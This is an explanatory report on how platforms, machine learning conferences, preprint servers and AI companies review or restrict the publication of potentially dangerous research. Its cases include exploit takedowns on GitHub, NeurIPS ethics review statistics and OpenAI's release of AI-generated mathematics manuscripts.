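After GitHub removed Jang's code, a copy stayed up on GitLab, as Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) notes. Vice, CyberScoop and The Record give no figures for attacks before and after the removal, so their reports cannot show whether the removal protected anyone. Ten groups were already attacking, so the effect of one public exploit would also be hard to isolate.

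In the Nightmare-Eclipse case both leading hosts refused the code, but that did not stop its publication either. *Microsoft Had the Researcher Banned Rather Than Fix the Bugs They Found* (Zukas, 2026) dates the first release to 2 April, so people had about seven weeks to copy the earliest tools before GitHub acted. After the second ban, the researcher published on a personal blog, and sympathisers put the code on several smaller sites (Punto Informatico's *Exploit per Windows*). LevelBlue's account includes two exploits not among the original six. The ban probably had some security benefit, since an obscure site reaches fewer people than GitHub, though Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* concludes that it had none. The ban also provoked a threat of further releases on 14 July.

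A ban also can't keep a flaw secret if someone else finds it. The most serious flaw in the Exploitarium collection was in libssh2, a component of many other programs. Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same flaw through the usual private channel. Deleting bikini's exploit would have kept one working example from attackers, but it would also have made defenders' work harder. Ethan Andrews, an analyst at Federal Signal Corporation, used the collection to build 44 rules for detecting attacks and gave them away.

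Removing exploit code from GitHub can delay attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose 50,000 servers are unprotected and their owners fix 5 per cent of the remainder each day. Delaying unskilled attackers by a week would give owners time to fix about 15,000 servers, while a one-day delay would give them time to fix only 2,500. If a flaw has no fix, the delay protects nobody unless the software's maker uses the time to produce one or owners find another defence.

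AI may be shortening the delay. The security company Trail of Bits had an OpenAI model look for flaws in zlib, a widely used compression library. The company's *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) estimates that the model's one day of preparation would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. Specialists directed the model, and it was looking for new flaws, so the experiment does not show how quickly a novice could rebuild a deleted exploit. But if models also speed up rebuilding, removing Jang's code today might gain only hours instead of the days it once gained.

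GitHub is well placed to measure some of this. It could publish how often people downloaded an exploit before it was restricted, how many copies remained on the site afterwards, and whether attackers were known to have used them.

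## How does ethics review at machine learning conferences work, and what does it change?

Ethics review at machine learning conferences changes what authors write about their research more often than it changes the research. Reviewers flag hundreds of papers a year, but the conferences have reported very few rejections on ethical grounds. Most flags concern issues such as consent, privacy, data and bias. Few seem to concern results that someone could use to cause serious harm, the kind that worried biology editors.

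Unlike GitHub, a conference examines work before deciding whether to accept it. The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs conferences for research on language.

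### From impact statements to a code of ethics

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to add a statement of their work's broader impact on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the statement did not count towards the page limit. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), which analyses all 1,898 final statements, cites an earlier study of 300 of them, in which authors discussed subjects such as privacy, jobs and the environment.

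NeurIPS also tried out ethics review that year. Reviewers could flag any paper, but ethics advisers examined only the thirteen flagged papers with a good chance of acceptance. The chairs, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), reported that the conference rejected four of these because of ethical considerations and accepted seven conditionally. Some authors had to discuss risks more clearly, and others had to change the work itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

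In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist for authors. It also published ethics guidelines (NeurIPS, 2021) that asked authors to say, for instance, whether their data contained personal information. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning, and assigned them to every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), the chairs responsible, wrote in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the reviews were "educational, not prohibitive" at this early stage.

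NeurIPS (2023) announced a code of ethics in April 2023, after several years of work, and expected to revise it as new methods and applications appeared. NeurIPS (2026) prints the current text in its handbook for authors and reviewers. The code rules out two kinds of research altogether. The conference does not accept work whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity.

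Under the code, authors should consider and explain other dangers and take precautions against them. They should consider whether someone could misuse their technology to injure or kill people. If they expose a security flaw, they should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. They should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. But they should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. These demands can conflict, as in the biology editors' statement of 2003, and the code does not specify which should take priority.

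### How NeurIPS handles a flagged paper

Suppose a doctoral student has built a system that imitates anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech. It could help people who have lost the ability to speak, but a fraudster could also use it to phone parents in their child's voice and ask for money.

An author submits a checklist with her paper. She no longer has to write a separate section on broader impact, and anything she writes about harm must fit into the same nine pages as her results. Under the ethics code, she should explain whether others could use her method for fraud or impersonation.

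A reviewer or area chair (the person who oversees the reviews for a batch of papers) can flag the submission for ethics review. In 2026 the main ethics review took place from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. The ethics reviewers might suggest that the researcher release the model only to people who agree to a code of conduct. She can reply to their comments, and the area chair considers the whole exchange along with the technical reviews.

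The ethics reviewers only advise, as at the security conferences. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that only the ordinary programme committee decides which papers to accept. In extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

Even that rejection need not be final, since NeurIPS has advised authors in this position on how to improve the paper and invited them to resubmit it. In the one such case in the main track in 2021, the chairs did not think the authors could make the required changes before the deadline for final versions, so the rejection worked more like a delay than a judgement against publishing the research.

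NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects authors from public criticism over a flag that may be mistaken, but reviewers at the next conference may not know about a justified one. The student may also have posted her paper online before submitting it, since NeurIPS allows preprints.

A paper that raises ethical concerns could easily escape ethics review. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees to test how consistent their decisions were. The original committee flagged 23 papers and the duplicate committee flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, about 13 per cent of those the original committee flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged.

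The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Of the papers that received two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent and disagreed in about 26 per cent, based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because they thought the authors had presented the results poorly.

### How many papers do reviewers flag, and how many do chairs reject?

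The table shows how ethics review at NeurIPS has grown. The counts for 2022 to 2024 include the track for datasets and benchmarks, which attracts a higher share of flags. The other rows cover only the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 received ethics review | – | – |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
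| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | No figure | – | 641 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from a post by the 2023 ethics chairs (NeurIPS, 2023), which calls its statistics preliminary. For 2022, it gives 362 flagged papers in the main track and 112 in the datasets track. An earlier post, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), gives 419 and 81, or 500 in all, which would make the 2022 rate 4.6 per cent. Neither post explains the difference. A few late flags can't account for it, because the main-track count is lower in the later post while the datasets count is higher.

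The 2023 chairs welcomed the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A change to the review form might also explain some of the fall. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without saying why, and 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue. In 2023 reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. The rate rose to its highest level yet in 2024, according to the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS (2024)).

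Ethical rejections haven't risen as fast as flags. In 2021 the chairs accepted eight main-track papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical concerns, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one on ethical grounds, and the datasets track rejected another partly for that reason. In the datasets track in 2022, the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 papers and considered the problems in four of them severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track chairs made the final decisions, which Luccioni and colleagues do not report. The 2023 post and the fact sheets for 2024 and 2025 give no figures for ethical rejections. Cranor and colleagues advise conferences to publish the number of ethics reviews and their broad outcomes, and NeurIPS could do so without identifying anyone.

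Most flagged papers fail for reasons other than ethics. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16 per cent of them, and authors withdrew 29 per cent. The conference rejected nearly all the rest without relying on the ethical concern, and their authors can submit them elsewhere without meeting any conditions first.

Ethics review depends on the people who handle papers noticing ethical problems, and growth makes that harder. NeurIPS main-track submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale made it more likely that less experienced people would handle papers.

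Ethics reviewers were in short supply as well. NeurIPS (2024) asked each of them to review up to five papers. Two reviews for each of the 958 flagged papers would have required 1,916 reviews, slightly more than the 1,885 that 377 reviewers could write at that limit. A year later, NeurIPS (2025) reported 641 ethics reviewers, enough to review about 1,600 papers twice each at the same limit.

### Do reviewers flag dangerous research?

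The published NeurIPS counts do not separate misuse or dangerous capabilities from other concerns. The closest category is "inappropriate potential applications and impact", and the review form's example of it was human rights concerns. Reviewers chose this category for 52 main-track papers in 2021, 47 in 2022 and 76 in 2023. The 76 papers were about 19 per cent of the main-track papers flagged in 2023, fewer than for bias and discrimination (122), privacy and security (91) or inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms (83).

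Even among those 76 papers, probably few resembled the H5N1 studies. Bengio and colleagues list facial recognition, police profiling and tools for generating fake news as examples of common problems in 2021. These can harm people, but the worry is often about who will use a system and on whom. Their closest example to the biology cases is an attack on a publicly deployed system, published without properly informing the system's operator first.

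The *Nature* journals flagged about one biology submission in 2,600 as potentially dangerous. At that rate, NeurIPS would have had about five such papers among its 12,345 main-track submissions in 2023, too few to detect in its published totals. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether dangerous papers are rare in machine learning or whether reviewers miss them.

The review forms also do little to encourage reviewers to look for misuse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 form, on which the ethics flag is optional and none of the six areas of expertise reviewers can choose from is specifically about misuse. A reviewer worried about a model that finds software flaws might choose "inappropriate potential applications" or "privacy and security", but the form's example for the second is personal information. A separate box for serious misuse would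 remind reviewers to consider it and let the chairs count how often reviewers flagged it.

Ethics reviewers need more than a ticked box to know what to examine. Luccioni and colleagues report that more than 112 main-track papers in 2022 were flagged without explanation. The security researchers who spoke to Hantke and colleagues disagreed about whether to use a simple flag or a severity score, but agreed that reviewers should justify a score in writing.

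NeurIPS's ethics chairs have been reluctant to punish authors for research that others could misuse. Luccioni and colleagues wanted to educate people about harms and dual uses rather than penalise authors for important technical work. That approach is reasonable when a better explanation can reduce the harm, but it works poorly for the rare paper whose method is itself dangerous.

### How ICLR and the ACL conferences differ

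For ICLR 2023, five senior organisers sorted 190 flagged papers before any went to the ethics committee. They handled plagiarism cases themselves, along with papers on potentially biased but undeployed models that posed no immediate harm. The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail, giving priority to those with average scores above 4.5 out of 10. Five received conditional acceptance. The organisers accepted the others after clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so they apparently rejected none on ethical grounds.

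Sorting by score saves effort on papers that will be rejected anyway, but their authors then get no ethics advice before trying another conference. ICLR also counts cheating in the review process as an ethics issue. In 2024, it described violations of its code of ethics that consisted of plagiarism, submitting the same paper to two conferences, and collusion.

The ACL conferences publish more about what happens to flagged papers. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) records 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. Authors withdrew or organisers desk-rejected about 20 papers before that review. The ethics committee found minor issues in 24 papers and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. At the ACL's North American conference in 2021, the chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and later rejected one of them (NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*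 (2021)). Most of the conditions concerned human subjects and the terms on which authors had collected data from websites.

Most of these conferences now receive their papers through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* give dual use as an example of an ethical issue, which is more explicit than ICML's form. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn reviewers not to request a full ethics review just because a section is missing, a mistake that accounted for many flags.

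At ACL, too, the ethics committee advises the programme chairs, and it has little time to do so. The 2025 *Ethics Chair Handbook* sets targets for sorting flagged papers within 48 hours and for giving the chairs recommendations at least 48 hours before authors hear the result.

### Do authors change the research after a flag?

A conference has little control over a paper after rejecting it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) investigated what authors did after a rejection. They used ICLR because it publishes every submission and its reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

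They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. The number of flagged papers per year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been withdrawn by their authors or rejected by ICLR. The researchers searched a publication database for later versions, allowing for changed titles and authors, and selected 601 likely matches. They read each pair and kept 446.

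For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They then put the paper in one of five categories:

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

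Changes to wording include a longer discussion of harms, a clearer statement of limitations or a more modest claim. Changes to procedure involve matters such as consent, oversight and access to data, while changes to methods involve data, models, evaluations and experimental design. The voice-cloning student would change her paper's wording if she added a paragraph about fraud, and her procedure if she restricted access to the model.

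In 76 papers (17 per cent), the methods or procedures had visibly changed to address the concern. Some authors removed information that could identify people or obtained consent, and others added safety evaluations or changed how they released their data.

To learn why, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but some of those concessions were missing from later versions. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors hoping for acceptance had stronger reasons to address the technical criticisms.

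The researchers also invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three replied. One described review as "mostly to filter out papers". Another accepted several of the criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling, but thought the main criticism was about presentation. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers are too few to represent hundreds of research teams, but their accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

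The 17 per cent figure may understate what flags achieve. The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. It also leaves out accepted papers, where the chairs can insist on changes, as they did with the eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS in 2021. Some flags called for no change. If about 35 per cent were unfounded, as the two ethics reviewers' verdicts at NeurIPS suggest, the 76 changed papers would be about 26 per cent of those with a real problem. Ethics reviewers also often ask only for a fuller discussion, so for some of the 153 papers with new wording, that wording may have been all the reviewer wanted.

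The estimate could also be too high, because a change that matches a reviewer's concern may have another cause, such as a technical criticism, a new audience or the project's development between submissions. Sorting into categories also required judgement. Four researchers did it by hand and met regularly to compare their decisions, but they do not report how often they agreed. The findings come from one conference, and rates might differ at others.

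These limits make the exact percentage uncertain, but the main finding probably still holds. Even allowing for unfounded flags, most traced papers with a real problem returned without a visible change to the flagged methods or procedures. This is unsurprising because conference reviewers, like journal editors, usually see a paper only after most of the work is done.

The study would miss any influence of ethics review on research that has not yet started. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own ethics reviews, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Such reviews could change a project before it starts, though Luccioni and colleagues give no evidence of how often they do.

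### Should authors have to disclose earlier flags?

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a flagged paper should confidentially tell the new conference the category of the concern and whether they changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer could then look at the issue. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, its scores or the name of the earlier conference, and the new conference would be free to reach a different conclusion.

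This would address a weakness also seen in the horsepox case, where one journal's refusal gave the next editor no information. It would be especially useful in machine learning, because an unchanged paper may well not be flagged again. Since authors would pass on the information themselves, the first conference would not have to reveal a confidential manuscript.

The main objection is that a single reviewer can raise a flag by ticking a box, and many flags are mistaken. If authors had to disclose every flag, they would keep answering accusations that no ethics reviewer had endorsed. Requiring disclosure only when an ethics reviewer had confirmed the problem would be fairer and reduce the work. If about three quarters of ICLR's 1,100 flagged papers in 2026 were not accepted, the same share as in the whole study, disclosing every flag could produce some 800 disclosures. However, conferences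 would then have to send more flagged papers to ethics reviewers, including the low-scoring ones that ICLR gave less priority in 2023.

Conferences would also need a way to detect authors who did not disclose a flag. For papers from ICLR they could search the public reviews, but for NeurIPS and ICML they would need the organisers' help. There is some precedent for such cooperation. ICLR worked with other conferences in 2024 to find duplicate submissions, and NeurIPS's code already allows it to tell its sister conferences who has violated the code. ACL Rolling Review would be a convenient place for a trial, because it already handles submissions for several conferences.

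Nishi and colleagues also suggest an ethics review before authors submit a full paper, so that reviewers could examine plans for collecting data and running experiments. This might prevent more harm than disclosure, but researchers would have to choose a conference while their plans could still change, and organisers would have to find reviewers for many projects that never became papers. Neither measure would affect a team that puts its paper online and never submits it to a conference.

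## Do arXiv and company websites let AI researchers bypass reviewers?

Machine learning researchers can easily publish without a reviewer's consent. An author can put a paper on arXiv within days, whatever a conference later decides, and a company can publish on its own website without outside approval. arXiv rejects some papers, but mostly for poor scholarship. Conferences can rarely keep a result from the public, but they still influence academics, who need accepted papers for their careers.

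### Papers in use before the decision

In October 2018 Google researchers posted a paper on arXiv about BERT, a language model that outperformed earlier systems on many tests. They presented it at the ACL's North American conference the following June. By then other groups had built on it. A team in South Korea, for example, had posted BioBERT, a version for biomedical text, in January 2019. If the conference had rejected the BERT paper for fear of misuse, people would already have been using the method.

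ICLR's reviewers have even less control over release, because the conference posts every submission online during review, without the authors' names. At NeurIPS and ICML, authors choose whether to post early, and they have good reason to, because a preprint establishes who had an idea first and lets others start citing it.

Until early 2024, the ACL barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names between one month before the deadline and the decision, so that reviewers would not learn who had written a paper. The rule would have done little for restraint, because an author could post the paper five weeks before the deadline.

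### The revolt against closed journals

Biology has a few powerful journals with professional editors, such as *Science* and *Nature*. Machine learning researchers twice declined to give journals a similar position. In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a subscription journal, resigned and backed the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which was free to read online. In 2018, when the publisher of *Nature* announced a subscription journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence*, more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to submit to it, review for it or edit it.

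Both protests were about cost and access. The researchers did not object to peer review, which JMLR conducts like other journals. *Nature Machine Intelligence* started publishing in January 2019 despite the boycott. But the field continued to publish mainly through conferences and arXiv, so it has no editor with the standing that Bruce Alberts and Philip Campbell had in the H5N1 dispute.

### What arXiv checks

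A new author needs an endorsement before submitting to arXiv, usually from someone who already publishes there in the same field. Volunteer moderators then check whether the paper is genuine scholarship and in the right subject category, but they do not review it as a journal would. arXiv can refuse a paper for reasons such as copied text, a lack of original research, or inflammatory or fictitious content.

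arXiv's usual grounds for rejecting a paper don't seem to cover results that someone could misuse. arXiv reserves the right to reject any submission, so a moderator who noticed a danger could probably act on it, but nothing in the procedure prompts moderators to look for one. The student with the voice-cloning system would have little trouble posting her paper if it was original and well written. If she later regretted posting it, she could mark it as withdrawn, but readers could still open the earlier version.

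arXiv has become stricter since 2025 because of the number of papers it receives. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, gives 20,569 submissions for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026, and attributes the growth to AI-written papers. Many of these contain errors that a careful author would have caught. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv and three other repositories, and estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 citations that language models had invented.

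In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. In January 2026, arXiv stopped treating a university email address as sufficient endorsement for a first-time author. According to RMF24, each user can now submit no more than two papers a month and have no more than three active submissions, and authors must declare any use of AI.

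These rules are meant to keep out bad papers and reduce the moderators' workload. They might delay a dangerous paper by an unknown author who cannot find an endorser, but they would hardly affect an established researcher with one good paper. The rule on review articles is a more interesting precedent because it requires peer review before arXiv posts them. arXiv could in principle require the same for research with a high risk of misuse, though someone would first have to define that category.

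### Screening for harm at bioRxiv and medRxiv

The two main preprint servers for biology and medicine already screen papers for potential harm. bioRxiv's screeners check for plagiarism, unscientific content and material that could pose a risk to health or biosecurity. medRxiv, which takes clinical research, has health professionals among its screeners because patients and doctors may act on a paper before peer review.

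The best-known restriction came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when bioRxiv stopped accepting papers that predicted treatments from computer modelling alone. Its managers were worried about false hope rather than weapons. They thought such claims should be peer reviewed first, because screeners could not judge whether the modelling was sound or the drugs were safe. Authors could still send the work to a journal, so the restriction delayed one type of paper.

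There seem to be no published counts of papers that either server has refused over biosecurity, so it is hard to say how many the screening stops. It did not keep Boston University's hybrid coronavirus study from being posted, though experts disagreed about how dangerous that study was.

Musunuri and colleagues put more of the responsibility on authors. They think authors should consult experts and the authorities before posting research that could be misused. Many authors would have nobody obvious to ask. The Global Health Security Index, which the same article cites, found that only 1 per cent of countries had adequate review for research on especially dangerous pathogens.

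If arXiv had screened for misuse too, and flagged papers as rarely as the *Nature* journals did, about one in 2,600, its screeners would have had some 15 to examine in September 2026. If they had flagged 2.9 per cent, as the NIH reviewers did with progress summaries, they would have had nearly 1,200. Both rates come from biology, and much of arXiv is physics and mathematics, so the true figure could be well outside this range. A small panel could handle 15 papers a month, but finding the right 15 among 40,000 would be much harder.

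### Publishing on a company's own site

AI companies publish much of their research themselves, in technical reports that describe a model and its test results, system cards that describe its risks and safeguards, and research posts on single findings. The company decides what to include and when to release it, without needing an outside editor's approval.

This practice has grown quickly in mathematics. In February, OpenAI posted *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented an unreleased model's attempts at ten research-level problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, the company released a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten more results. The model had produced the arguments, but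 the company's staff took responsibility for the results. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics.

Few proofs could hurt anyone, so self-publishing mathematics usually carries little risk. One exception is lattice cryptography, which Axios lists among the subjects in which OpenAI's models have produced results. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems being hard to solve, and a company that found an efficient way to break it could publish the method like any other theorem.

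### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Later that month it said the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but did not say which. Mathematicians complained that they could not check claims without proofs.

OpenAI approached several of them about setting up an external advisory board. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) says its members decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group instead. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* states that OpenAI formed the group, but AGMAI's own account is more reliable on this point. AGMAI's nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power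 over any company's decisions.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for advice and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It explains that people who write a mathematics paper are expected to understand the argument, verify it and take responsibility for it, but someone can now prompt a model for a proof without being able to do any of these. The group also made recommendations for companies that continue this testing anyway.

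OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on GitHub a week later. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and they fall into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. The table compares the release with the main recommendations, as described by AGMAI, Business Standard and Alonso's (2026) *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*.

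| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on proprietary models | Used an unreleased model and gave no date for releasing it |
| Prompt publication | Published within weeks of announcing the results |
| Details of the model, prompts and computing power | Gave estimates of computing power and the number of problems tried, but not the prompts or the model's name |
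| An independent repository | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives run by the community |
| Money for studying the results, managed by outside non-profits | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

OpenAI followed some of the recommendations at least in part, so Peter Woit is too harsh when he writes in *Slopocalypse*, a post on his Columbia University blog, that the company completely ignored them. But it did not follow the first, the only one that asked for restraint in doing the research. Like the NSABB in 2011, AGMAI could only advise, but the NSABB's advice went to editors who could have refused the papers. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the 722 manuscripts. GitHub could have taken them down, but they broke none of its rules, and OpenAI could have posted them on its own website instead.

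arXiv's limits would have been a real obstacle. At two papers a month, one person would need about 30 years to post 722 manuscripts. A team of 30 would need a year, and arXiv does not accept an AI program as an author, so each of them would have had to put their name to proofs that they might not understand.

### Checking the proofs after release

Other people started finding mistakes almost immediately. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release, because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The withdrawals explain why it counts 719 manuscripts and earlier reports count 722.

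OpenAI had also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to Techno-Science, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. The rest depend on human readers, who had not asked for the work. A Lean version that passes this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, provided that the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims, but it does not show that the result is new or important.

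The quick corrections are the best argument for publishing first and reviewing afterwards. Hundreds of specialists can look for errors at once, and a faulty proof does little damage in the meantime. The argument does not apply to dangerous results, where the harm may come from the first people who read them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the company keeps earlier versions public when it makes a correction. This is good practice for a proof, but it would make matters worse for an attack method, which would stay available after its authors regretted publishing it.

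Some mathematicians have tried to withhold their cooperation instead. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* describes a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, a US-based group with a reported 752 members, which urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and to be sceptical of this way of publishing. The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence* threatened to deprive the journal of the papers and reviewers it needed to operate. OpenAI needs mathematicians less, because it can produce and publish manuscripts without them. It still needs them to confirm that the results are correct and worth having, so a widespread refusal could reduce the credit it receives.

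### How much do companies still send to journals and conferences?

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a study of 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of them, or 52.4 per cent, had never led a published research paper. Together the companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, about 0.1 per cent. The study is a bioRxiv preprint and had not been peer reviewed.

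These figures do not show that companies contribute almost nothing to AI research. The study covers start-ups, so it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which publish a great deal. Many of the 317 start-ups probably sell products based on other companies' models and have little research to report. The Korean version of the article, 장's *기업가치 10억달러 넘는 AI 기업 52.4%는 논문이 0편*, adds that the count misses internal company documents and research whose authors did not state their affiliation.

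A company can evidently be very influential in the field while few of its staff publish regularly. OpenAI received 39.4 per cent of all citations to the group's papers, more than any other company, yet only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers. It employs about 4,500 people, though many are not researchers.

Companies also have little financial reason to seek a reviewer's approval. The study found practically no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and the number of papers it had published. A start-up whose paper NeurIPS refused on ethical grounds would therefore have little to fear from its investors, and it could immediately post the paper on its own website.

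### What authors still need from conferences

Academics do have something to lose by bypassing reviewers. As in computer security, a doctoral student needs papers at the leading conferences to get a good research job, and her supervisor needs them for promotion and grants. A widely read preprint can make the student well known, but a hiring committee with 200 applications will usually look for accepted papers first. Some company researchers have the same incentive, since 38 per cent of the 1,988 company authors that Loisel and his colleagues identified also held a post at a university or research institute.

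Easy self-publication has not reduced the demand for conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the tenfold increase is slightly exaggerated. Thousands of authors who could have used only arXiv also went through peer review.

But researchers still want acceptance, and they can get it without withholding anything while they wait. The voice-cloning student can post her paper and model in May, submit the paper to NeurIPS, and answer an ethics reviewer's questions in July, by which time thousands of people may have downloaded the model. If the chairs reject the paper, her CV has one fewer conference publication until another conference accepts it.

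Conferences could use their influence over careers to affect what authors release before review. The NeurIPS chairs, for example, could apply the conference's existing rule on safeguards for high-risk models to anything the authors put online before submitting, and reject the paper if they ignored the rule. The student would then have a reason to hold back her model in May, although she could still post the paper. Security conferences similarly expect authors to warn a manufacturer before submission.

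Such a rule would work only if the other leading conferences adopted it too and reviewers searched for what the authors had released. In surveys at two computer science conferences in 2021, more than a third of reviewers said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. The rule would not affect a company team that never intended to submit its work.

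## What does internal publication review at AI companies hold back, and why?

Internal publication review is how a company decides which of its employees' research to make public. In most publicly known disputes, staff or journalists accused an AI company of holding back work because it would help a competitor or make the company look bad. Companies have also cited public safety, mostly as a reason for withholding models and technical details. Outsiders can rarely check the actual reason for a decision.

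### Why an employer can stop a paper

Suppose the student with the voice-cloning system takes a job at an AI company and continues the work there. Her manager approves the project and sees results months before any conference would. The company normally owns her research, and her contract forbids her from disclosing confidential information. If she posts the paper without permission, she could lose her job and perhaps face a lawsuit. She can't resign and publish the research at a rival either, because it still belongs to her old employer.

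72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information. An employer's specialists can also judge what a new method makes possible, which most editors lack the knowledge to do. The employer's weakness as a gatekeeper is that it has to weigh the public's interest against its own.

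An employer can block a paper much more easily than it can stop the ideas in it from spreading. A researcher who moves to another company remembers which experiments worked, and other laboratories may find the same thing independently. A company that refuses too many papers may also lose the researchers who write them, and good researchers are hard to replace. According to 72news.ru, the most sought-after can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great influence over their employers.

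### Publishing a paper and releasing a model

A company decides separately whether to let people use a model and whether to tell them how it works. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-2 mainly concerned the model, although they are often cited as a case of withheld research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation.

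OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it looked for signs of misuse, and shared the full model with a few outside research groups. It released the full model to everyone in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already built and released a model of the same size in August, so the delay lasted about six months in practice. It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm.

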